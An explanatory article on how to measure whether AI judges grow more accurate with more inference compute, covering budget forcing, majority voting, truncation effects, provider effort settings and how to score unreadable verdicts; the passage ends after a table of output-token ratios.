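# How to measure whether AI judges become more accurate with more inference compute

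## What is a judge scaling curve?

A judge scaling curve plots the quality of an AI judge's verdicts against the inference compute used to produce them. An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of another model. Developers use judges to grade answers that no simple program can check, to compare models, and to produce reward signals for training. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs. Whoever runs the judge can increase it by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, or by asking it several times and combining the answers. The compute used to train the judge stays the same along the curve.

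The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate responses and returns a verdict R. In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge gives a single response a score or a label such as "correct". In pairwise judging (n = 2), the judge usually picks the better of two responses.

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then lowers the new price by 20%, and the question is how the final price compares with the original. Response A is "the same" and response B is "4% lower". A pairwise judge has to choose between A and B, while a pointwise judge would see response A by itself and should mark it wrong. An ordinary language model can make the pairwise choice in a single token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one). A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before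 giving a final answer, first writes something like "100 becomes 120, and 80% of 120 is 96", and then outputs "B". The tokens before the final answer are its thinking tokens, and together they form its trace.

### Longer traces and more votes

There are two basic ways to use more compute on the price question. In sequential scaling, the judge writes a longer trace, in which it checks the arithmetic again or tries a different starting price. In parallel scaling, the experimenter runs the judge five times from scratch, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the runs differ, and takes the majority verdict. These terms are also standard for models that solve problems, and *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) treats both methods as ways of letting a model "think longer".

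A reasoning model normally determines the length of its own trace. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal scaling, because the stopping policy is in the trained weights. To get a particular length, an experimenter has to impose it, for instance by budget forcing, which cuts the trace off at a limit or prevents the model from ending it. Parallel scaling, according to the survey, succeeds when at least one sample is right and the combining rule selects it. When a judge chooses between A and B, a handful of runs will often include both answers, so at least one is usually right. Most of the difficulty is then in combining them.

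*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction-following, reports results for both kinds of scaling on the same models. It scores judges by rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge's ordering of the responses matches the reference ordering and about 0 when the two are unrelated. On checks of individual constraints, the judge GLM-4.6 scored 0.284 with thinking off, 0.422 with thinking on, and 0.460 with a majority of three verdicts. Qwen-3-32B improved much less across the same settings, from 0.253 to 0.285 to 0.298. An on/off comparison gives only two points, so it can show that thinking helped these judges but not whether the last thousand tokens of thinking helped as much as the first.

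*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions by treating everything a model could write as a tree, where each fork is a choice of next token and each leaf is a finished text. Extra compute can go into one path, into many finished paths that a rule reduces to a single output, or into a search that compares unfinished paths, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. Many practical systems combine these approaches.

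The three methods fail in different ways. A judge that misreads response B early in a single trace can recover only by correcting itself later in that trace. If it writes many complete traces, some may avoid the misreading, but the rule that combines them may still pick the wrong verdict. Search over partial traces can use compute more efficiently than either, but it may discard the opening of the only trace that would have reached the right verdict, and later compute can't recover that trace.

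### The formal definition

Hariri and colleagues define the curve as an average score at each budget. In slightly simplified notation:

G(B) = E[ Uₓ( ô(x, ξ, B) ) ]

They had models that solve problems in mind, but the definition carries over to judges if the symbols mean the following:

- B is the budget, the most that the procedure may spend on one case. The experimenter has to declare its unit, such as tokens or calls to the model.
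- x is one case: a question together with the response or responses to assess. Cases come from some distribution, which in practice means a benchmark.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the procedure's own randomness. The same judge can return different verdicts on the same case at the same budget.
- ô is the output, here the verdict.
- Uₓ is the score of that verdict on case x, in the simplest version 1 if it agrees with the benchmark's label and 0 if it does not.
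- E is the average, over cases and over the randomness together.

Suppose a benchmark has two cases, and with a budget of 1,000 tokens a judge is right in 90% of runs on one and 50% on the other. Then G(1,000) is the average, 0.7. A single pass over the two cases can only give an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a published point is an estimate of G(B). B is a maximum, so a judge with a budget of 8,000 tokens may stop after 300. A plot against the budget will then look different from a plot against the tokens used.

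G(B) describes a whole procedure. Hariri and colleagues include in it the checkpoint (the exact version of the trained model), the prompt, the decoding settings that control how the model samples tokens, and the rules for combining outputs and for stopping. Changing any of these can produce a different curve. In their clearest demonstration, which tested problem-solving rather than judging, they collected 80 answers from one Qwen3 model to each of 120 competition maths problems. Accuracy was 75.56% with one answer, 78.33% when they chose the most frequent of the 80, and 65.83% when they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. Both rules used the same stored answers, so the choice of rule alone determined whether the curve rose or fell.

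In this literature, "scaling" means only that performance varies with the budget. Hariri and colleagues state in their definition that scaling does not imply improvement.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) defines a judge as a function of its token budget, built from a prompt, a decoding step of at most B tokens and a parser that extracts the verdict. The paper tests small open models at budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens, with 64,824 judgments per setting. The models judge whether a response is correct, given a reference solution or answer. With the larger budget, Phi-4's score fell from 89.55% to 87.17%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 77.45% to 86.62%. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that could run at both settings did better with 10 tokens.

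The prompt changed along with the token budget, so thinking may not explain the whole result. The 10-token prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the 8,192-token prompt told it to reason step by step. The experiment therefore compares two complete procedures, which is useful for choosing between them but less useful for learning what the extra tokens did.

### Scaling the judge and scaling the candidates

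A judge scaling curve is easy to confuse with a curve from best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N responses to a question and a judge picks one. An experimenter can keep the judge fixed, raise N, and plot the accuracy of the chosen response against inference compute. The judge's total compute also rises because it reads more responses, but the compute for each assessment does not.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this second situation. The generator is a regression model that draws k guesses at a number. The true answer depends on a set of "teacher" weights. The judge makes its own prediction using its own weights, and scores each guess as minus the squared distance from that prediction, so closer guesses score higher. If the judge's weights equal the teacher weights, the judge is perfect. The procedure then draws one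 guess at random, favouring high scores more strongly at lower temperatures. At temperature zero it always takes the top-scoring guess, which is best-of-k selection.

With a perfect judge at temperature zero, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k² once k is large. More guesses also keep helping if the judge's weights are close enough to the teacher's, but if they are far off, the error can fall to a minimum at some finite k and then rise, roughly because a bigger pool contains more guesses that suit the judge's mistaken standard. Halder and Pehlevan also saw such a minimum in real models, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering school maths questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct judging with a simple prompt, though they offer this only as a qualitative check. The result helps determine when to stop generating guesses, but doesn't show whether more reasoning would have improved Mistral's verdicts.

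To measure the judge, the experimenter has to keep the responses fixed. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, using records of AI agents attempting computer tasks. They measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. The share rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with sixteen. They treat picking the best of N attempts as a separate problem, with its own algorithm.

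*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) contains both kinds of experiment. In the first, the judge has to find the first faulty step, if any, in each of 3,400 written maths solutions. Performance is measured by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 75.5 with one pass over each solution, 77.8 with a vote over eight passes, and 78.6 when it examined every step in a separate call. Solutions averaged between seven and eight steps, so the last two methods made about the same number of calls.

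In that paper's second experiment, judges select among candidates. Reasoning judges with 8 candidates beat non-reasoning evaluators with 64 candidates by 4.30 to 6.63 points, using similar total compute. This is good evidence about how to divide compute between generating and judging, but it isn't a scaling curve for a single judge, because the reasoning and non-reasoning evaluators are different models.

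Another reason to keep the two apart is that the candidates affect how well the judge performs. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one. The judge did worse than chance on questions where the generator was rarely right, and improved as correct answers became more common. This relationship persisted when every pool contained exactly two correct and six wrong candidates, so the proportion of correct candidates in the pool cannot fully explain it. In terms of the formal definition, a new generator changes the distribution of cases, which can shift the judge's curve even if the judge is unchanged.

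Ji and colleagues dealt with this by storing the candidates and applying different selection rules to them. On the same candidates, majority voting reached 63.82%, and rules that also used the judge's rankings reached about 71%. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) instead deliberately measures the judge and generator together, scoring a judge by how much it improves a generator's output.

The terms papers use do little to distinguish these experiments. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building judges, uses "judge-time compute", while other papers use "evaluation-time compute" or "verification scaling". In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), "judge scaling" means replacing a 12-billion-parameter judge with a 72-billion-parameter one. A larger judge uses more compute per token, but it is also a different checkpoint, so it is probably best treated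 as the start of a new curve rather than another point on the old one.

### What the curves help people decide

Someone who wants better verdicts can use longer thinking, more votes or a larger judge. Developers face this choice when they build reward models, the judges whose scores steer training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 combined verdicts from a 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well on one benchmark, Reward Bench, as a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the paper's main benchmarks, the smaller judge scored 67.9 with one verdict, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32, so most of the gain came from the first eight.

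Researchers who use a model to grade other models' work face a similar choice, and they can't change it partway through because a study needs the same judge throughout. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared judges on 200 proofs with human grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass/fail decision on 84% of the proofs both at its default setting, which cost $7.07, and at high reasoning effort, which cost $28.61. A vote among three cheap models matched Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.5%, for $1.73 against $32.45. Two hundred proofs are too few to rank the leading judges, but the price differences are large.

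*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that majority-vote curves for a single judge change little after three to five votes, because voting averages out random errors but leaves the ones the judge makes every time. Reducing those repeated errors requires trying longer thinking or a different judge.

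## How can an experimenter set how long a judge thinks?

An experimenter must make the same judge think for different lengths on the same cases to find out whether longer thinking corrects its repeated errors. A special marker in the model's output separates the trace from the verdict. The model takes each new token as input before producing the next one. Anyone who controls this loop can insert or block a token, and the model will continue from the altered text as if it had written it.

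An experimenter can control the length of a judge's reasoning trace in four main ways: cutting it off, stopping the model from ending it, asking for a length in the prompt, or training the model to keep to a length. Providers of closed models offer effort settings, which work differently. Researchers developed the four methods mostly on models that solve maths problems. The methods work the same way on judges, but the numerical results may differ.

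### Cutting the trace off

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They trained an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 reasoning traces to make s1-32B. To limit how long the model thinks, their software counts thinking tokens and, at the maximum, appends the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", so that the model gives its current best answer. In the shop-price example, a judge cut off after "100 becomes 120, and" would have to choose between A and B before calculating 80% of 120.

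A model also needs tokens to write its answer after it finishes thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) includes these in the total budget. On AIME, a maths competition, it allows up to 4,096 tokens for thinking and 120 for the answer, for a total of 4,216.

A cap only sets a maximum, so a judge that never uses more than 3,000 tokens without a cap will give the same results at caps of 4,000 and 16,000, apart from randomness. The judge does the same amount of thinking at both caps, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that more thinking wouldn't help.

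### Preventing the judge from stopping

To impose a minimum thinking length, the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker and usually appends "Wait" to the trace. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised s1-32B's accuracy from 50.0% (15 problems) to 56.7% (17 problems). Accuracy leveled off by the sixth insertion, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

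The evidence that the word "Wait" itself helps is weak. With two extensions, the model scored 53.3% on AIME with "Wait" and 50.0% with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, a difference of one problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, no version beat the model's 93.0% without any extension.

### Asking for a length

The simplest method, writing the limit into the prompt, works badly. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a maximum number of tokens, only 40% of their runs stayed within it. When they instead stated a maximum number of steps, each meant to be about 100 tokens, the model wrote longer steps if allowed few and shorter steps if allowed many, so the total barely changed. Telling the model in general terms to think for a short or a long time had some effect, but this gives only two lengths, and the experimenter can't choose what they are.

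Marjanović and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, also fails to follow token budgets stated in the prompt. They argue that it can't monitor the length of its own reasoning and wasn't trained to.

An experimenter can also sample repeatedly until a trace fits the length limit. For s1-32B, getting a trace under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, probably because the short traces were the ones that had started well. This method selects traces by length, so the resulting accuracy curve can't show what extra thinking does to a given trace.

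### Training the model to keep to a length

Training can make a model respect a limit, but Marjanović and colleagues saw accuracy drop when they trained a model to stay within a given budget. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their model could not count tokens reliably even after being trained to do so.

Training under a limit may also produce a model that just writes less. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model's outputs hit the token limit for the first 2,000 training steps, then shrank and settled at around 350 tokens. *Budget Internalization* describes a related trade-off, in which training to a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but gives up some of the gain from longer thinking. It used "Wait" to extend the traces of a Qwen3.5-4B model trained at 4,000 tokens. At the largest setting, 64,000 tokens,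 this added about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem on average, but accuracy had stopped rising by the 16,000-token setting.

Training changes the checkpoint, which is the bigger problem for a scaling curve because a judge trained to think for 1,000 tokens and one trained to think for 4,000 belong on different curves. Training a single judge to follow any requested length avoids this, although the curve then describes the retrained judge and not the original.

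### Three numbers for comparing the methods

Muennighoff and colleagues propose three criteria. Let A be a set of runs on the same benchmark. For each run, let a be the number of thinking tokens used (taken here as the average per case) and f(a) the accuracy.

- Control = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max]. This is the share of runs that stayed within the limits the experimenter set. Usually there is only an upper limit.
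- Scaling = the average, over all pairs of runs with a < b, of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). This is the accuracy gained per extra token.
- Performance = max f(a), the best accuracy in any run.

Take an invented judge whose prompt states a token limit:

| Limit in the prompt | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 62% |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 72% |

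Three of the four runs stayed within their limit, so control is 75%. Performance is 74%. Scaling is the average slope across the six pairs of runs. The slopes are 8, 4, 1.43, 2, 0.33 and −0.5 points per 1,000 tokens, so scaling is 2.54.

That average is positive even though the last doubling of thinking made the judge worse. It also depends heavily on the shortest run, which used 1,000 tokens. Without that run, three pairs remain and the average falls to 0.61. An experimenter can therefore quadruple this judge's scaling score by adding one run in which the judge has too little time to think. Performance also tends to rise with the number of runs, because it is a maximum over noisy measurements.

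In the s1 comparison on AIME 2024, budget forcing had 100% control, a scaling score of 15 and a best accuracy of 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt had 40% control, a scaling score of −24 and a best accuracy of 40.0%. Telling the model in general terms to think for a short or long time had the highest scaling score, 25, but that score came from two runs, and the best accuracy was only 36.7%. It would be a mistake to choose a method by its scaling score alone.

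### How much of the rise comes from truncation?

The left side of a budget-forcing curve usually comes from traces the experimenter cut short, and the right side from traces the experimenter extended. Wu (2025) tested the two parts separately on AIME 2024 in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*.

For truncation, Wu set each model's highest cap at a length that fewer than 10% of its outputs exceeded, then lowered it in steps. Accuracy rose with the cap for all four models tested, including two ordinary Qwen2.5 models with no training on long reasoning traces. This happens because problems need solutions of different lengths, so each lower cap cuts off more of them before the answer. Models with short outputs began to lose correct answers when the cap was about 100 tokens below what they needed. The s1 model, whose traces are repetitive, sometimes still answered correctly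 with a third of its output.

Extending the traces had a much smaller effect. Over repeated runs, inserting "Wait" twice raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 28.3% to 30.0% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 15.6% to 18.9%, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 77.8%. After the first "Wait", between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time. s1's accuracy began to fluctuate after the fourth insertion because its answer to one problem kept switching between right and wrong. Raising the sampling temperature made the text less repetitive but lowered accuracy for most of the models.

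Wu concludes that truncation is the main, and perhaps the only, source of the apparent scaling. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a small benefit from "Wait", but they are also too few to show that the two extra problems s1-32B solved were not due to chance.

A rising truncation curve is evidence that stopping a judge early makes it less accurate, but not that the judge would do better with more time than it normally takes. Readers can only tell these two claims apart if the plot marks where the judge stops on its own.

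Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) do mark the natural point in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on three maths datasets, using caps to make thinking shorter than its natural length and repeated "Wait" to make it longer. In one combination of model and dataset, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. An experimenter who stopped at 1,100 would have reported only the rise. Accuracy also rose and then fell in the other combinations.

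They also ran a second design in which every trace at a given budget had the same length, with budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens. The software kept adding "Wait" until the trace reached the target length, then closed it. This makes the horizontal axis unambiguous, but it pads the reasoning on easy problems and may still interrupt it on hard ones. Accuracy again declined as the budget grew.

Their explanation is that extra thinking makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, an answer is a point on a line, drawn from a bell curve whose centre lies a distance d from the best answer, and the reward is another bell curve around the best answer. If S is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

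(1/√(2πS)) · exp(−d²/(2S)),

which rises until S = d² and falls afterwards. Some spread helps a model whose typical answer is wrong, since a few answers land near the right one. Too much spread scatters them everywhere. Measurements on the smallest model fit this story, with the entropy of its answers (a measure of how varied they are) growing as they added "Wait". Ghosal and colleagues call the initial gain an illusion, which seems too strong. If average accuracy really goes up, the user gets more correct answers, whatever the mechanism.

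Other experiments found similar declines. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced restarts raised average thinking from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy fell steadily. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra tokens became harmful beyond 12,000, but that accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and at up to about 8,000 on the hardest. A single curve for a whole benchmark averages over these peaks, so its shape depends partly on the mix of easy and hard cases.

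It's unclear how much of the decline is due to longer thinking itself. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found that repeating "Wait" destabilised models. Their method keeps only the prompt, the first attempt and the shortest later reconsideration in the model's memory. Accuracy then stayed higher and more stable over a wide range of forced reconsiderations. At least part of the usual decline may therefore come from the accumulated, sometimes contradictory text that the model has to attend to.

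### Capping a judge's thinking

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applies truncation to pairwise judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for choosing the better response and −1 otherwise. The judge thinks, closes its trace, and names "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2". To produce the scaling curve, the experimenters set a limit on thinking tokens and cut off any trace still open when it reached that limit. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, accuracy rose with the limit for all three sizes.

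They also limited the text *after* the thinking to 100 tokens. Otherwise, a judge whose thinking was cut off at 500 tokens could keep reasoning in its verdict. It might then use 2,000 tokens but be plotted at 500, and the plot would overstate accuracy at low budgets.

They chose 100 tokens because every response they examined from the 32-billion-parameter judge used fewer than that after the thinking ended. This is sensible, but in those responses the judge had finished thinking. A judge interrupted in the middle of a comparison may write more before giving its verdict, and 100 tokens could run out first. The check would be more convincing if it also covered truncated traces.

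Wu's point applies here because this is a truncation experiment. The rise shows that these judges use the thinking they normally do, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone made them think longer.

A reasoning judge with almost no thinking budget is probably a poor substitute for a judge trained to answer directly, and using it as the no-thinking baseline for such a curve would exaggerate the value of thinking. The same paper also reports results for judges trained on the same data to give a verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, this direct judge scored 90.4% on RewardBench overall, against 91.2% for the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge was well ahead in the reasoning category (98.3% to 90.9%), but the direct judge was ahead on difficult chat comparisons (85.1% to 81.1%).

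### The Thinking Jev curve

A model that chooses among listed options can give a more detailed curve. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) obtained similar behaviour from the open model Qwen3.5-4B, then added a version called Thinking Jev, in which the model thinks under a fixed budget before choosing. The prompt states the limit, and the software enforces it. When the reasoning trace ends or hits the limit, the software closes it, appends "Best answer: [", and reads the probability the model gives each option number. The software can always read the verdict because the model never writes it as free text.

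They tested this on 231 public questions from JevBench:

| Thinking budget | Accuracy | Average tokens used | Traces finished | p-value against no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | – | – | – |
| 128 | 82.7% | 128 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 80.5% | 255 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 512 | 84.8% | 462 | 104 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 89.2% | 711 | 133 | 0.001 |
| 2,048 | 91.8% | 1,115 | 162 | below 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 94.8% | 1,822 | 172 | below 0.001 |

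There was no significant gain up to 256 tokens. The model spent its first tokens restating the task, and at a budget of 128 tokens, 206 of the 231 traces still opened this way. The improvement at 512 tokens could also be due to chance, since thinking corrected 17 answers and turned 9 correct answers wrong. From 1,024 tokens onwards, the gains were clear and continued with every doubling. Li and Wagle also tested two other versions of the prompt at budgets up to 1,024 tokens, one of which told the model at the cutoff that time was short. Both gave much the same results.

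An experimenter who tested only 0, 128 and 256 tokens would have concluded that thinking did not help this model. The table also confirms that a limit in the prompt only weakly controls how long a model thinks. The model was told that its thinking would end at 512 tokens, but more than half of its traces still reached that limit.

At 4,096 tokens, the software cut off 59 of the 231 traces, and those 59 accounted for 11 of the 12 remaining errors. The questions behind them were probably harder, so the difference in error rates doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. It does suggest that accuracy had not yet peaked.

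JevBench contains multiple-choice, yes-or-no and grading questions, not pairs of responses to compare, so its results don't establish 512 tokens as a rule for judges. A judge reading two long answers may need far more tokens to get past the preamble.

### When the judge gives no readable verdict

In most experiments, the judge writes out its verdict and a program searches the text for it. This fails if the judge runs out of tokens before reaching its verdict, which can happen when a tight limit covers all output and nothing closes the trace. Laddha and colleagues left three reasoning models out of their 10-token setting because the models used all ten tokens on thinking. Closing the trace doesn't always help. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that kept correcting itself after the request for a final answer, until the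 limit cut it off mid-sentence.

If the analysis counts these cases as wrong, the curve partly measures whether the judge managed to finish. The following invented judge has the same accuracy at both budgets whenever it gives a readable verdict:

| | 512-token cap | 4,096-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | 60% | 98% |
| Correct among readable verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Correct overall, unreadable = wrong | 48% | 78.4% |
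| Correct overall, unreadable = coin flip | 68% | 79.4% |

The judge gains 30 points, 11 points or nothing, depending on the rule for scoring unreadable cases. Dropping those cases can bias the comparison, because the judge tends to finish the easy ones, so the cases left at 512 tokens may be easier than those left at 4,096. Scoring them as coin flips is reasonable for a pairwise judge that has to choose, but not for a judge that gives a score out of ten.

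Laddha and colleagues handle unreadable verdicts well. They classify each verdict as "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Undefined", count undefined verdicts as errors, and report the share of readable verdicts beside the accuracy. For the smallest Qwen3 model, that share fell from 98.06% to 95.31% as the token limit rose from 10 to 8,192. Accuracy rose by about 8.5 points, from 67.92% to 76.37%. Dividing each accuracy by the corresponding share of readable verdicts gives a gain of about 10.9 points.

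For each budget, a paper should report how many traces ended on their own, how many the software cut off, how many verdicts the software could read, and the rule for scoring cases without a readable verdict. If the experimenter reran failed cases, the compute total should include the tokens from the failed attempts.

When a judge's reasoning is cut off, its verdict can be readable and still poorly reflect what the trace contained. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) cut off traces from seven reasoning models and gave them to Jev, which chose the answer in place of the original model. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, this improved accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the questions where the trace was cut off. Some of that gain comes from Jev's own ability, since it averaged 68.0% without any trace, more than the 65.5% that the reasoning models reached when forced to answer after 500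 tokens. Still, low accuracy under a tight cap can result from the model being bad at answering from an incomplete trace, as well as from too little thinking.

### What is possible without open weights

| Method | What the experimenter has to control | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Close the trace and request the verdict | The text inside the trace | Sets a maximum |
| Block the end marker and add "Wait" | The choice of tokens during decoding | Sets a minimum |
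| Ask for a length | The prompt | Unreliable |
| Sample until a trace fits | The prompt, plus a count of thinking tokens | Selects traces by length |
| Train for a length | The weights | Depends on the training |

An experimenter can use all five methods on a model with open weights. With a closed model, the experimenter can always ask for a length, and can sample until a trace has the right length if the provider reports the number of thinking tokens. A plain limit on output tokens is a poor replacement for budget forcing because it cuts off the output without prompting the judge for a verdict. The experimenter can train a closed model only if the provider offers training, and only on the provider's terms.

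Open weights help only if the experimenter also controls the decoding. Wu ran four models through an API, and ending the partial response with a request to stop reasoning was not enough to make them answer. Replacing the system prompt with an instruction to answer directly worked for three. The fourth, the distilled DeepSeek-R1, kept reasoning, so Wu had to leave it out of the truncation test. Its weights are public, and anyone running it locally could have closed the reasoning trace. Changing the system prompt also affects the other three models' curves, because their truncated answers came from a different prompt than their complete ones.

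## What do low, medium and high effort settings change?

With a closed model, the experimenter usually controls thinking through an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", sent with each request. The provider decides what each level means and can change the meaning with the next model. The levels don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens, so the experimenter has to wait until the judge finishes to measure how much thinking it did.

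### What the providers promise

OpenAI describes its effort parameter as guidance to the model on how much to think. From lowest to highest, the values are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high") and max, though some models support only some of them. At a given level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on hard ones. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do more work at any effort level, so papers should report the mode as well as the level.

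Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for the Claude models, calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model writes, including any explanation that comes with a verdict. The model also determines on each request whether to think at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* used to say that Claude always thinks at the two highest levels, but Anthropic now says no level guarantees thinking.

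Raising the effort setting can change both how often a judge thinks and how long it thinks when it does. Suppose a judge thinks about 20 of 100 cases at low effort, for 500 tokens each, and about 90 of them at high effort, for 1,000 tokens each. Average thinking rises ninefold, from 100 tokens per case to 900, although the judge thinks only twice as long when it does think. Reporting the share of cases with no thinking alongside the average would let readers separate the two changes.

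Google calls its effort setting a thinking level. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash defaults to medium and Gemini 3.1 Pro to a different level, but the two models wrote about the same number of reasoning tokens on the same cases.

Some current models can't provide a no-thinking baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that disable thinking. The lowest point on their accuracy curves has to come from low effort, and they may still think at that setting.

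### Token budgets are disappearing

Older closed models, including earlier Claude models and Gemini 2.5, let experimenters set a thinking budget in tokens. This is closer than an effort setting to a quantity they can plot on a horizontal axis. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists the token budget as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards and points users to effort instead. Experimenters can't use the same control to repeat the older models' accuracy curves on newer models.

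In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave two Gemini 2.5 models reasoning budgets between 256 and 2,048 tokens on factual questions. On one benchmark, accuracy rose by more than 6% as the budget increased to 1,024 tokens, then stopped rising. The models often couldn't finish their reasoning under the small budgets, so the gain is largely the truncation effect that Wu found with budget forcing.

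The remaining hard limit is a cap on total output, which can cut a judge off before it gives a verdict. The user still pays for the tokens already used. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, and Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to reach the cap at high effort and above.

If the experimenter uses the same token cap at every effort level, most of the verdicts lost to the cap will be at high effort, and counting them as errors will make extra thinking look harmful. Budget forcing tends to make extra thinking look more helpful than it is.

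### What the provider reports back

OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of thinking tokens in each response's usage data. In an example from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens were thinking tokens. For models that take a token budget, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends checking the same field to see how many thinking tokens the model actually used.

OpenAI returns no reasoning text through its interface. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and many Claude models return an empty field by default. The usage count covers the full reasoning, so an experimenter who counted the words in the summary instead would plot the wrong values on the horizontal axis.

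The experimenter can therefore measure the length of a closed judge's reasoning but can't read it. Li and Wagle could explain the flat start of their curve because their judge's traces were readable.

### Which level did the judge actually use?

If a request doesn't specify an effort level, the model uses its default, which can differ between versions. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 defaults to none, while OpenAI's earlier models default to medium. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. Someone who upgrades a judge without setting the effort may change both the model and how much it thinks.

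Software between the experimenter and the model can also change the setting. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, converts effort levels into token budgets for Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5. Low becomes 4,096 tokens, medium 10,000 and high 16,000, while xhigh and max both become 32,000, so a curve over all the levels would contain the same setting twice. For Claude Opus 5.5, Inspect accepts "none" but leaves thinking on. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, accepts a thinking budget for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it. An experimenter who varied that budget would get a flat accuracy curve whether or not more thinking makes the judge more accurate.

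Rao and Callison-Burch faced several of these difficulties when they tested three inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges graded 5,003 cases, each pairing a piece of writing, such as a chemistry answer or a chatbot reply, with one criterion from a rubric. Human ratings supplied the correct verdicts.

Their main runs, on 19 September 2026, set no effort level. The documented default was medium for Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek's own service defaults to high, but they used DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which doesn't document its default. They later requested specific levels through LiteLLM, a library that gives different providers a common interface. LiteLLM passed the value to OpenAI unchanged, converted it to a thinking level for Gemini, and forwarded it to OpenRouter for DeepSeek. They don't know whether DeepSeek applied the level they requested.

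To work out which level had applied in September's main runs, they repeated part of the experiment eight days later, on 106 pieces of writing with 529 cases. They ran each judge with no effort setting again, with medium, and with high. The table gives the typical number of output tokens relative to the main run:

| Later run | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort requested | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
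| Medium | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| High | 1.39 | 2.26 | 1.12 |

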